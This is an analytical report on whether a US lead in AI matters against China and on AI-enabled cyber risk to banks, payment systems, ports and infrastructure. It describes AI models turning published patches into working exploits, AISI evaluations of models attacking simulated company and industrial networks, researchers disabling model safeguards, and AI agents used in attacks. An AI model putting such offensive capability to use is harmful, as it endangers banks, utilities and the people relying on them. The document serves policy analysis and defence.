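China also gets access to American chips in ways that export controls don't fully prevent. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in South-East Asian data centres. American law allowed this because it restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use.

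In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers. Since then, Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as a result. That would be good evidence that rented chips and distillation had been keeping the gap small.

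Automated research could make chips matter more. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this cycle will get faster as AI does more of the research. A side with too few chips might then be unable to speed up when the leader does, as in the example of the 45-fold gap.

### The case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has gained the advantage by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. If ability still doubled every four months, a lead of 12 to 24 months would make American models 8 to 64 times as capable as Chinese ones.

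The paper gives three main reasons for wanting so large a lead:

- Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and powerful AI might remove that limit, so it matters who builds it first.
- A government could put a new military ability to use within weeks of a model acquiring it. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure.
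- A close race pushes companies on both sides to skip safety work, while a comfortable lead would give democracies time for it and make China more willing to cooperate.

Anthropic's argument about safety is consistent with the race models in which a leader far ahead has time to take precautions. The argument holds only if the leader uses that time for precautions, yet Anthropic urges the United States in the same paper to speed up its use of AI.

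In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies to Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but most of his objections apply to the paper too. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other can't stop, such as attacking infrastructure when the other side's systems can't detect the attack or repair the damage. AI also can't fly a fleet of drones until somebody has mined the minerals and built the factories needed to make them.

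Anthropic says the US and China are competing on adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability as well as on the models themselves. It accepts that a country with weaker models could come out ahead by using them better. It rejects the word "race" because it sees no finish line.

Bauschard's other two objections are harder to answer. The first is that Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, yet assumes when he writes about China that the same AI will obey its government. The second is that a large American lead might provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic argues in its paper that an overwhelming lead would instead deter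 aggression. Both claims could hold at different times, since a lead that already exists may deter aggression, while one that is visibly approaching gives the other side a reason to act early.

#### Would a lead be decisive?

Some advocates of racing go further than Anthropic and expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discusses the doubts of Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang traces the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang says the AI might provide this advantage by crippling an enemy's command systems, or by improving itself so fast that nobody catches up with its owner's science.

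Wang doubts it because China is only months behind. If an American laboratory built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow soon. Unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in a world war, but it is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

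Wang's argument depends on how long AI capability takes to double. If it takes four months or more, a follower a few months behind has models perhaps half as capable as the leader's, a gap far too small for world domination. If the doubling time fell to a month and the follower lacked the chips to keep up, being a few months behind would no longer be reassuring. Even then, the leader would have to turn its research advantage into weapons, defences or control of an enemy's systems before the follower caught up or retaliated. Those who think a lead could be decisive have described how that might happen, but they have not shown that it could happen fast enough. The sceptics have the stronger argument on today's figures, though they should be less sure of it if AI research comes to run by itself.

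### From a better model to other people's systems

The fastest way to turn a lead in AI into damage elsewhere is to attack software, because that requires no factory. When someone finds a flaw, the software's maker publishes a fix, which every user then has to install. The fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed it is in more danger after publication than before.

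Most attacks use flaws that are already public but that the victim hasn't repaired. Installing a fix can take a long time. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical staff often have to test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require them to shut something down. Shutting something down is awkward for an office and much worse for a bank or a port.

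Users had some protection because few people could turn a fix into a working attack. Anthropic's security researchers say this shortage of experts no longer matters much. They gave 21 recent fixes for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, which produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios reports that Mythos first demonstrated a flaw after 31 minutes and took 5.7 hours to complete its slowest attack. It also built eight working attacks from 18 fixes for the Firefox browser. Anthropic's public models could also build some attacks once the researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

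In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had made working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 a time. The model used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, so users could not have protected themselves by installing an update.

Human attackers have become fast too. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw became public. They took less than ten hours to exploit a flaw in another tool, Marimo. The report doesn't establish that AI helped them.

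A lead can help defenders while it lasts. With early access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a single month than in the whole of 2025, according to Anthropic. AISI puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to seven months. It treats this as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get equally good ones without safeguards. That is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but far too short to patch equipment whose owners seldom dare to switch it off.

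AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

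No defenders monitor these networks, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are a better guide to neglected systems than to well-guarded ones. Attempts have also become cheap. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

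## Risks to payments, banks and markets

Banks rely on old software, many outside suppliers and systems they can rarely switch off, so they are often slow to repair the flaws that AI finds. They also depend on one another to move money, so an attack on a few banks could leave customers of other banks unpaid.

### How a payment reaches another bank

Suppose a company with an account at Ash Bank owes £1 million to a supplier that uses Birch Bank. Ash can subtract the money from the company's balance, but Birch will credit the supplier only if Ash pays Birch. Both banks hold money, called reserves, in accounts at the central bank. Ash sends an instruction to the central bank's settlement system, which checks that Ash has enough reserves and moves £1 million to Birch's account. The payment is then final, so Birch can safely credit the supplier even if Ash fails an hour later.

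Large payments usually settle one at a time in this way. Britain's system for them is CHAPS, and the euro area's is part of a group of services called TARGET. Many smaller payments go through other systems, which add up what each bank owes and is owed, then use reserves to settle only the difference.

A bank can send out far more in a day than it holds in reserves, because it reuses the money other banks send it. This is efficient as long as payments arrive on time.

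Many of the banks also run the same operating systems and open-source programs, rent computing from the same few cloud companies and send instructions over the same messaging networks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that AI matters to financial stability mainly because it lets attackers find and use flaws in shared technology faster and against more targets.

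Software flaws are more likely to stop payments at two banks if both use the same program. Suppose two banks use completely different programs, and each has a 1% chance this year of a flaw that stops its payments. The chance that this happens to both is 1 in 10,000. If they use the same program, and any flaw in it would stop payments at both, the chance is 1 in 100.

### From one flaw to a shortage of money

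The banks and numbers in this example are invented. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each pay £1 billion an hour to each of the other three. Each bank therefore sends and receives £3 billion an hour, and its reserves stay at £6 billion.

The banks Cedar and Dogwood use the same remote-access program. On Monday evening its maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw. The banks plan to test the fix before installing it, but overnight an attacker uses AI to work out the flaw from the fix and breaks into both. At 10:00 on Tuesday the banks shut down their payment systems to stop the attack from spreading.

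Cedar and Dogwood can no longer send money, but they still receive it, because their reserve accounts are on the central bank's computers. Ash and Birch each still send £3 billion an hour but now receive only £1 billion an hour, all of it from the other.

| Time on Tuesday | Reserves of Ash and of Birch | Reserves of Cedar and of Dogwood | Payments Cedar and Dogwood have failed to send |
|---|---|---|---|
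| 10:00 | £6 billion each | £6 billion each | None |
| 11:00 | £4 billion each | £8 billion each | £6 billion |
| 13:00 | Nothing | £12 billion each | £18 billion |
| 17:00 | Each owes the central bank £8 billion | £20 billion each | £42 billion |

By 13:00 the two banks that escaped the attack have run out of reserves. Nobody has stolen anything and all four banks are still solvent, but the money is stuck in the wrong accounts.

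Ash and Birch could protect themselves by refusing to pay Cedar and Dogwood. They would then have enough reserves to keep paying each other, but only £2 billion of the usual £12 billion an hour would settle, so an attack that stopped half the banks would have stopped five-sixths of the payments.

They could instead borrow from the central bank, as the last row of the table assumes. If each bank has £10 billion of government bonds to pledge and can borrow 95% of their value, it gets £9.5 billion, enough to last until the system closes at 17:00. If Cedar and Dogwood are still down on Wednesday, the remaining £1.5 billion lasts 45 minutes.

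By now the computer failure has become a financial crisis. Many companies have not received money they were expecting, and some can't pay wages. Birch's customers don't know whether it uses the same program as Cedar. If they move £3 billion to a bank abroad, Birch loses as much as it would in another hour and a half of one-sided payments. Ash and Birch might sell bonds to raise cash, but heavy selling would lower bond prices and reduce what they could borrow against the bonds they kept.

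Real banks with more reserves would have more time. With £30 billion each, Ash and Birch could have kept making payments for 15 hours without borrowing. The example leaves out a worse possibility, in which the attacker alters the banks' records. Cedar and Dogwood would then have to work out which payments were genuine before they could restart.

### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. According to the company, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and had gone undetected in more than a million automated tests. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos succeeded in 84% of attempts on a test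 of attacks against Firefox, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model.

Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically to do this, and that the abilities had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any developer, American or Chinese, that builds a good enough programming model may also build a powerful hacking tool without intending to.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities.

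Within days Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jay Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, called in the heads of big Wall Street banks to discuss what Mythos had exposed. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the IMF's spring meetings. They had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict and government debt, but Mythos dominated the conversation, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Morgan Stanley and BNY were testing it too.

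Most European banks and regulators could not test Anthropic's model. One banking executive told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the threat was obviously serious if the company's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said no governance framework existed for such models. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* reports that British banks received access at the end of April. It also quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warning that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

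Access could also be withdrawn. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, discussed this risk in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026). According to the report, access programmes had grown to include some EU institutions, though not in every member state, before Anthropic suspended access to its latest models, citing US export controls. The board warned that a government could use access to these models as leverage over the EU, or use the models themselves to put pressure on its financial system.

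A bank without Mythos still benefits when someone else uses it. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, Microsoft's fix also protects banks in Frankfurt and Nairobi if they install it promptly. But those banks can't use Mythos to search the programs they wrote themselves or bought from a small local supplier. Adrian and colleagues expect poorer countries to suffer most because their banks have fewer specialists to install fixes and rely more on small suppliers, which are often slow to publish them.

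Restricting access to the model is defensible, since an attacker needs only one careless user to get hold of it. However, restricting access by nationality leaves allied countries' banks easier to attack, and American banks exchange payments with those banks every day.

### What the financial authorities argue

The IMF's first full response, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026), argues that attackers have the advantage because AI finds and exploits flaws faster than institutions can repair them. Large losses could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt markets. The IMF acknowledges that the best hacking models were not yet widely available, and that specialised financial software is harder to attack because outsiders can't read its source code, as they can with open-source software. It expects both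 protections to weaken quickly.

The IMF therefore wants banks to assume that some attacks will succeed. It recommends that they limit how far an intruder can get, for example by separating office email from payment systems, and practise recovering. It also wants regulators to test whether banks could survive an attack on many of them at once. Adrian and colleagues made the same case at greater length in June. They cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from one computer to others on the same network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but if its figure is even roughly right, a bank that takes hours to respond will often be too late to stop an intruder from spreading.

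In August Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 group of large economies as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The FSB (2026) described AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier models. Bailey asked governments to take steps towards the safe release and deployment of these models. He also told banks to be ready to restore critical systems from "bare metal", according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026). This means rebuilding them on empty machines, in case the attacker has tampered with any remaining software. In the worked example, whether Cedar and Dogwood reopened on Wednesday would depend on whether they could do this overnight.

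Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* that the letter cited the July attack on Hugging Face. That attack shows what a group of AI agents can do without instructions from a person, but Hugging Face is not a bank and no payments stopped.

A paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimates that a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek's (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). These estimates are well above what AISI paid for its simulated attacks, but a criminal gang could afford even the highest. Defenders have to protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in.

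They also counted newly published critical software flaws, which averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day from 1 April to 18 May 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are searching it for flaws. More published flaws can also be good news, because someone usually has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos.

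Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the BIS, offer an economic reason for governments to intervene. Suppose it costs a bank £1 million to find a flaw in a program that 50 banks use, and repairing the flaw saves each of them £100,000. The search is worth £5 million to the banks together, but no bank would pay for it alone. Governments could therefore coordinate searches of shared code and make sure defenders get the best models before attackers do. The economists also want regulators to share information across borders and rehearse attacks through a software supplier.

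The IMF and the Financial Stability Board did not reach their conclusions very independently, although Stanciuc says they did and treats their agreement as a sign that the danger is real. The board's members include international financial institutions, and the BIS hosts its secretariat. All of these institutions were also reacting to the same few models. None of their published analyses estimates how likely a systemic attack is. Together, the analyses make a convincing case that banks are more exposed than they were in 2025, but they don't show that a crisis is probable.

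The European Systemic Risk Board goes furthest in imagining an attack by a state. In one scenario, a hostile government obtains a powerful hacking model that will probably leak within months. The government secretly breaks into payment and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign. When it can no longer hide its activity, it attacks early and gives the model to criminals to add to the confusion. The board does not estimate the scenario's probability, but the government's haste is plausible because a lead in hacking loses value as defenders repair flaws and rivals build similar models.

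### Gaining an advantage without breaking anything

A country with much better AI might instead profit from knowing more than everyone else. In another of the European board's scenarios, which comes close to this, intelligence services use AI to establish themselves inside large EU banks and central banks within three months. Payments continue as normal, but the spies steal confidential plans, which foreign companies use to win business and anticipate European decisions.

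AI could improve market forecasts without any spying. Suppose a currency moves by 0.5% a day, and a fund's AI predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time. The fund's expected gain is 0.05% a day. On a position of $10 billion, that is $5 million a day, or $1.25 billion over 250 trading days. This would be an excellent result for a fund but would hardly change the balance of power between the United States and China. If the fund's own trades moved the price against it by 0.05% each day, the whole gain would disappear. Larger trades would move the price more, reducing the gain per dollar traded.

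A government might also attack a currency, which is easiest when a central bank has promised to hold the exchange rate steady. Suppose a country has $60 billion in foreign reserves. The attackers borrow $20 billion worth of its currency and sell it for dollars, so the central bank has to spend $20 billion of its reserves to hold the rate. If this frightens other investors into selling $40 billion more, the reserves run out and the currency falls. If it falls by 20%, the attackers can repay their loans for $16 billion and keep $4 billion, minus interest.

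Speculators helped force Britain out of Europe's exchange-rate system in 1992 without any AI. Better AI might help an attacker judge when a central bank is close to giving up on defending its currency, or persuade other investors to sell. Adrian and colleagues already worry that fake news and impersonation could make stressed markets more volatile.

The United States and China are poor targets for such an attack. The dollar has no fixed exchange rate, and China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves and limits how much money people can take out of the country. A smaller country allied to one of them would be more vulnerable.

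These scenarios are much more speculative than a cyberattack. The official analyses concentrate on hacking, and there is no public evidence that a government has used a lead in AI to trade ahead of another country or weaken its currency. Even the forecasting advantage is an assumption, because being better at mathematics or programming doesn't make prices predictable.

Markets could also fall without anyone intending it. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) recommends that regulators watch for AI systems that follow similar strategies, since they might all sell at once. The Financial Stability Board also warns that optimism about AI has helped push up share prices while investors have been borrowing more, which could make a fall worse. The race has already moved markets. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly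 $600 billion of market value in one day, though the wider financial system coped.

### How well the system could cope

No AI-driven attack is publicly known to have disrupted the financial system as a whole. The European board notes that most cyber incidents in finance have affected single institutions. Attackers rarely reveal their tools, so some of them may have used AI in these incidents, but an outage that stopped several large banks would be hard to keep secret.

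Defenders have also had some time to prepare. The largest American banks began using Mythos in April, before criminals were known to have anything comparable. Banks in the United States, Europe and Japan have since sped up repairs to old systems, and smaller banks rely on warnings from larger ones, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. The European board expects AI to help defenders more than attackers over the longer term.

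It expects attackers to have the advantage before then, because a bank can't install hundreds of fixes as quickly as AI can find the flaws. Staff normally assess each serious flaw separately. If they hurry and skip the tests, a bad fix could itself stop payments. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies alone an estimated $5 billion or more.

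When a bank can't send its own payments, a simple fallback can help other banks keep paying. If central bank staff manually entered 32 payments of £500 million at 13:00 on behalf of Cedar and Dogwood, half to Ash and half to Bir​ch, the £16 billion total would give each of the two healthy banks the £8 billion it needs to keep paying until the system closes at 17:00. Thousands of people would still be waiting for wages or the money to complete a house purchase, but Ash and Birch would get through the day without borrowing.

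Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall. In the United States, a 7% drop in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A halt gives traders time to check whether alarming news is true, and it interrupts programs that are all selling at once. But a halt doesn't restart a bank's payments, and investors who need cash may sell other assets instead.

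Settlement systems have failed before without causing a crisis. CHAPS stopped for several hours in August 2023, and TARGET suffered a major outage in February 2025. Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that technical faults can spill over into important markets, but they are also evidence that those markets can withstand a day of disruption. The outages are an imperfect guide to an attack, because an intruder might obstruct repairs by corrupting the backups first or attacking again when the system restarts.

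A rival government would also have to consider the damage to itself. China owns hundreds of billions of dollars of American government bonds and receives dollars for many of its exports, so a collapse of American payments would hurt Chinese companies within days. That gives Beijing a good reason not to attack American banks in peacetime, but a much weaker one in a war over Taiwan, when trade might already have stopped. Fear of such losses would not deter a criminal gang or a country already cut off from the dollar.

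## Risks to ports, transport, energy and supply chains

Ports, power companies and telephone networks share much of their software with banks. The IMF therefore warned that one flaw could be exploited across several industries, Computer Weekly reported. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of money, but there is no equivalent remedy for a port that has lost track of its containers. About 90% of world trade travels by sea, according to Fortune's *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017).

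### From ship to shop

Imagine a refrigerated container of frozen prawns on its way from Vietnam to a supermarket in Birmingham, England. Software handles it at every stage.

| Stage | What the software does | If the software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Reserves space on a ship and issues the documents | New cargo waits at the factory, but containers already at sea keep moving |
| Voyage | Works out the ship's position from satellite signals | The crew navigates by radar and charts, more slowly near land |
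| Customs | Checks the declaration and releases the container | The container waits at the port, even if the cranes work |
| Terminal | Records where each container is and directs the cranes | Staff can't find the container |
| Road | Gives the lorry a collection time, and controls the pipelines that supply its fuel | Lorries queue at the gate, and some run short of diesel within days |
| Power grid | Keeps electricity supply and demand in balance | Cranes stop, and the prawns start to thaw after roughly a day |
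| Shop | Counts the stock and orders more | The prawns sit in a warehouse while the freezer in the shop is empty |

In most of these failures the ships, cranes and lorries still work, but staff don't have the information they need to direct them. A large terminal may hold 20,000 containers stacked five high. Without its records, staff have to walk along the rows reading container numbers, and they must move four containers to reach one at the bottom of a stack. Once the yard is full, ships can't unload.

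Many telephone networks and power grids also keep their equipment synchronised using the exact time broadcast by positioning satellites.

### What past failures cost

| Event | Cause | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | NotPetya, malware that spread by itself | Two weeks to fix, with some effects until mid-August | $250–300 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminals locked the company's office computers | About five days | A $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered, and fuel shortages in the south-eastern US |
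| DP World Australia, November 2023 | An intruder in the company's systems | Three days | 30,000 containers delayed |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update, with no attacker | Hours for some companies, five days for Delta Air Lines | More than $5 billion for the 500 largest US companies, including about $500 million for Delta |
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | A badly installed router, with no attacker | One evening, then a weekend of disruption | More than 18,000 flights cancelled |

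The American and British governments blamed the NotPetya cyberattack on Russia's military, which was attacking Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk was an unintended victim. Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported that Maersk could not accept new orders and that containers piled up at some of its 76 terminals. Staff kept some goods moving by using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017).

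Maersk's later results, reported in Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*, put the loss from the attack at 3% to 4% of one quarter's revenue. Although the company lost many of its computers for two weeks, the attack reduced its shipping volumes by only 2.5%, according to Supply Chain Dive.

Colonial's pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast. The criminals who hacked the company are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut it down because it couldn't be sure how far they had got. DP World, which handles about 40% of Australia's freight trade, likewise disconnected its ports from the internet after finding an intruder in its systems, according to DW's *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (2023). An attacker can therefore stop a port or pipeline without taking control of its equipment,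 if the owner shuts it down as a precaution.

Customers can make a shortage worse by buying more than usual. A filling station with four days' worth of petrol runs out in two if worried drivers buy twice as much. Australia's port closures in 2023, however, did not affect supplies to the main supermarkets, according to Verdict. DP World expected to move about 5,000 containers on the day it reopened. At that rate, the 30,000 delayed containers reported in SBS's *DP World* would take about six days to clear, even if no new ones arrived.

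Repairs can take much longer than finding the fault, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. The company withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand.

US air traffic control failed on 13 November 2026 because of one router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, told Congress that a technician had forced through the router's installation after it had already failed once. The router flooded the network with messages and disrupted both main and backup communications, according to Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*.

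The fault affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft landed safely because some radios and radar feeds kept working. The FAA found no evidence of an attack, but it had not known that its network had this weakness. This suggests that operators may not understand their own systems well enough to defend them.

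### Volt Typhoon

American officials say that Chinese government hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, are already inside some of the systems a wartime attack would target. In February 2024 American and allied agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, reported in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

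US authorities believe the hackers want to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, partly to slow a military mobilisation. Investigators found intrusions in Guam and near other American bases. China denies involvement, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said in February 2026 that the group was still active and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can remove the hackers but that many water utilities never will. Dragos (2026) has identified a second group linked to Volt Typhoon, which Lee says breaks into utilities and hands over the access.

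Dragos sells protection against such groups, but the US government is planning on the same assumption. In spring 2026, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a programme that tells operators to prepare for intruders who are already inside their systems. It also tells them to expect to lose internet access, telephone networks and outside suppliers in a major crisis, according to The National CIO Review (2026).

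Public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon's hackers gained access, but not that they used it to cause damage such as a power cut or a port closure. The American explanation, that they were preparing for sabotage, is still plausible because a small water company has few secrets that would justify five years of spying.

If the five-year figure is right, the hackers were inside some networks by early 2019, years before ChatGPT was released. A major power doesn't need advanced AI to get into another country's infrastructure. How much AI adds to the risk depends on how many more places it would let that power reach, and how quickly.

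### What a rapid AI lead would add

Factories, waterworks and power stations use small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers to run pumps, valves and motors. Attacking these controllers used to take specialists who understood both hacking and the machinery, and few people do.

Suppose a government has ten expert teams, and each needs three months to prepare an attack on one site. Together they can prepare attacks on 40 sites a year. If AI cuts the preparation time to a week per site, they can prepare attacks on 520.

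Attacking several sites at once can do far more damage than attacking them one after another. For example, four companies might each handle a quarter of a coast's cargo and have room for 20% more than their usual load. If one closes, the other three can carry 90% of the total. If two close, the remaining two can carry only 60%, so the shortfall rises from 10% to 40%. Maersk's customers could turn to other shipping lines in 2017, but they would have had fewer choices if several lines had failed together.

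AI might also help attackers adapt when defenders respond, and American agencies say it is already doing so. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write tools for attacking controllers made by the German company Siemens. The most targeted industries included energy, water, chemicals, and food and agriculture. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time attackers need. So far the hackers have been studying their targets and improving their tools, which the agencies think is preparation for disruption.

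In a broader warning on 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and infrastructure operators, but it did not say how many. The agents exploited the same flaws in the same ways as human attackers, but faster and against more organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. If that is right, ordinary precautions still work, but operators have less time to take them.

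#### What tests of AI have found

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete it. The Decoder reported that the model got stuck in the simulated office network and never reached the industrial equipment.

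AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts, the first successes by any model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute gave the model initial access to the network and, as in its other simulation, nobody was defending it.

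The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial systems and asked them for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The success rate was 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American open-weight model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

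An attacker could narrow the gap between 90% and 36% by asking more than once. If each attempt had an independent 36.2% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one workable plan 89% of the time. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly at the same problem, and the attacker would still have to recognise the workable plan.

Frenos sells security and did not name the models it tested, but it acknowledged the limits of its findings. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, and the tests did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without a person. Similarly, hackers who attacked a Mexican water utility in January 2026 used Claude to find its monitoring screens but failed to break into its controls.

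Leading in AI does not automatically protect a country's infrastructure. The United States may have the best models for finding security flaws, but a small-town water utility benefits only if someone uses those models to check its equipment and then repairs the flaws. Even if the United States leads, a much weaker Chinese model could help someone attack American utilities that haven't made those repairs.

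### What would limit the damage

Infrastructure is often old, and old controllers often have known flaws that attackers can use because nobody has repaired them. But two plants built in different decades may have little in common, so an attack prepared for one may do nothing at the other. AI weakens this protection by making each new attack easier to prepare, but the attacker still has to learn how the particular plant works. Some of that knowledge may exist only on paper or in its engineers' memories.

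Some equipment isn't connected to any outside network, so an attacker would need to send someone to it or trick an employee into connecting it. Mechanical safety devices, such as valves that open when pressure gets too high, work regardless of what the software does.

People can also take over from computers. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate the switches by hand. This would be harder at an automated port, which has fewer workers and some cranes without a driver's cab. Manual operation wouldn't help much if an attack wrecked a large transformer, because a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

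Spare stock delays the shortages that a disruption causes. If a supermarket's warehouse holds ten days' worth of prawns, customers won't notice a three-day port closure, but a two-week closure would leave the freezers empty for at least four days. A car factory that receives parts several times a day might stop within hours if deliveries were interrupted.

These limits make a brief national disruption much easier to imagine than a long collapse. They protect least against repeated attacks, because workers get tired, stocks run down, and an intruder still in the network can undo repairs.

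### Dependence without an attack

A supplier can cause some of the same trouble without breaking into anything. The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC made roughly 80% of the large cranes that unload ships in American ports. In 2024 congressional investigators reported that some of these cranes had modems the ports had not ordered. ZPMC denied that its cranes were a security risk, and the American ports' association said it knew of no breach.

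China could stop selling spare parts and software updates for the port cranes it supplies, a risk that gets less attention than sabotage. The cranes would keep working until something broke, so ports would lose capacity gradually, and replacing all the cranes would take years.

American AI companies could withdraw their services much faster, as some EU institutions found when Anthropic suspended access to its latest models. Even a modest loss of efficiency could create a large backlog at a port. Suppose a terminal receives 4,500 containers a day and can handle 5,000 using an American model to plan crane movements. If losing the model cuts capacity to 4,000, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 15,000 after a month.

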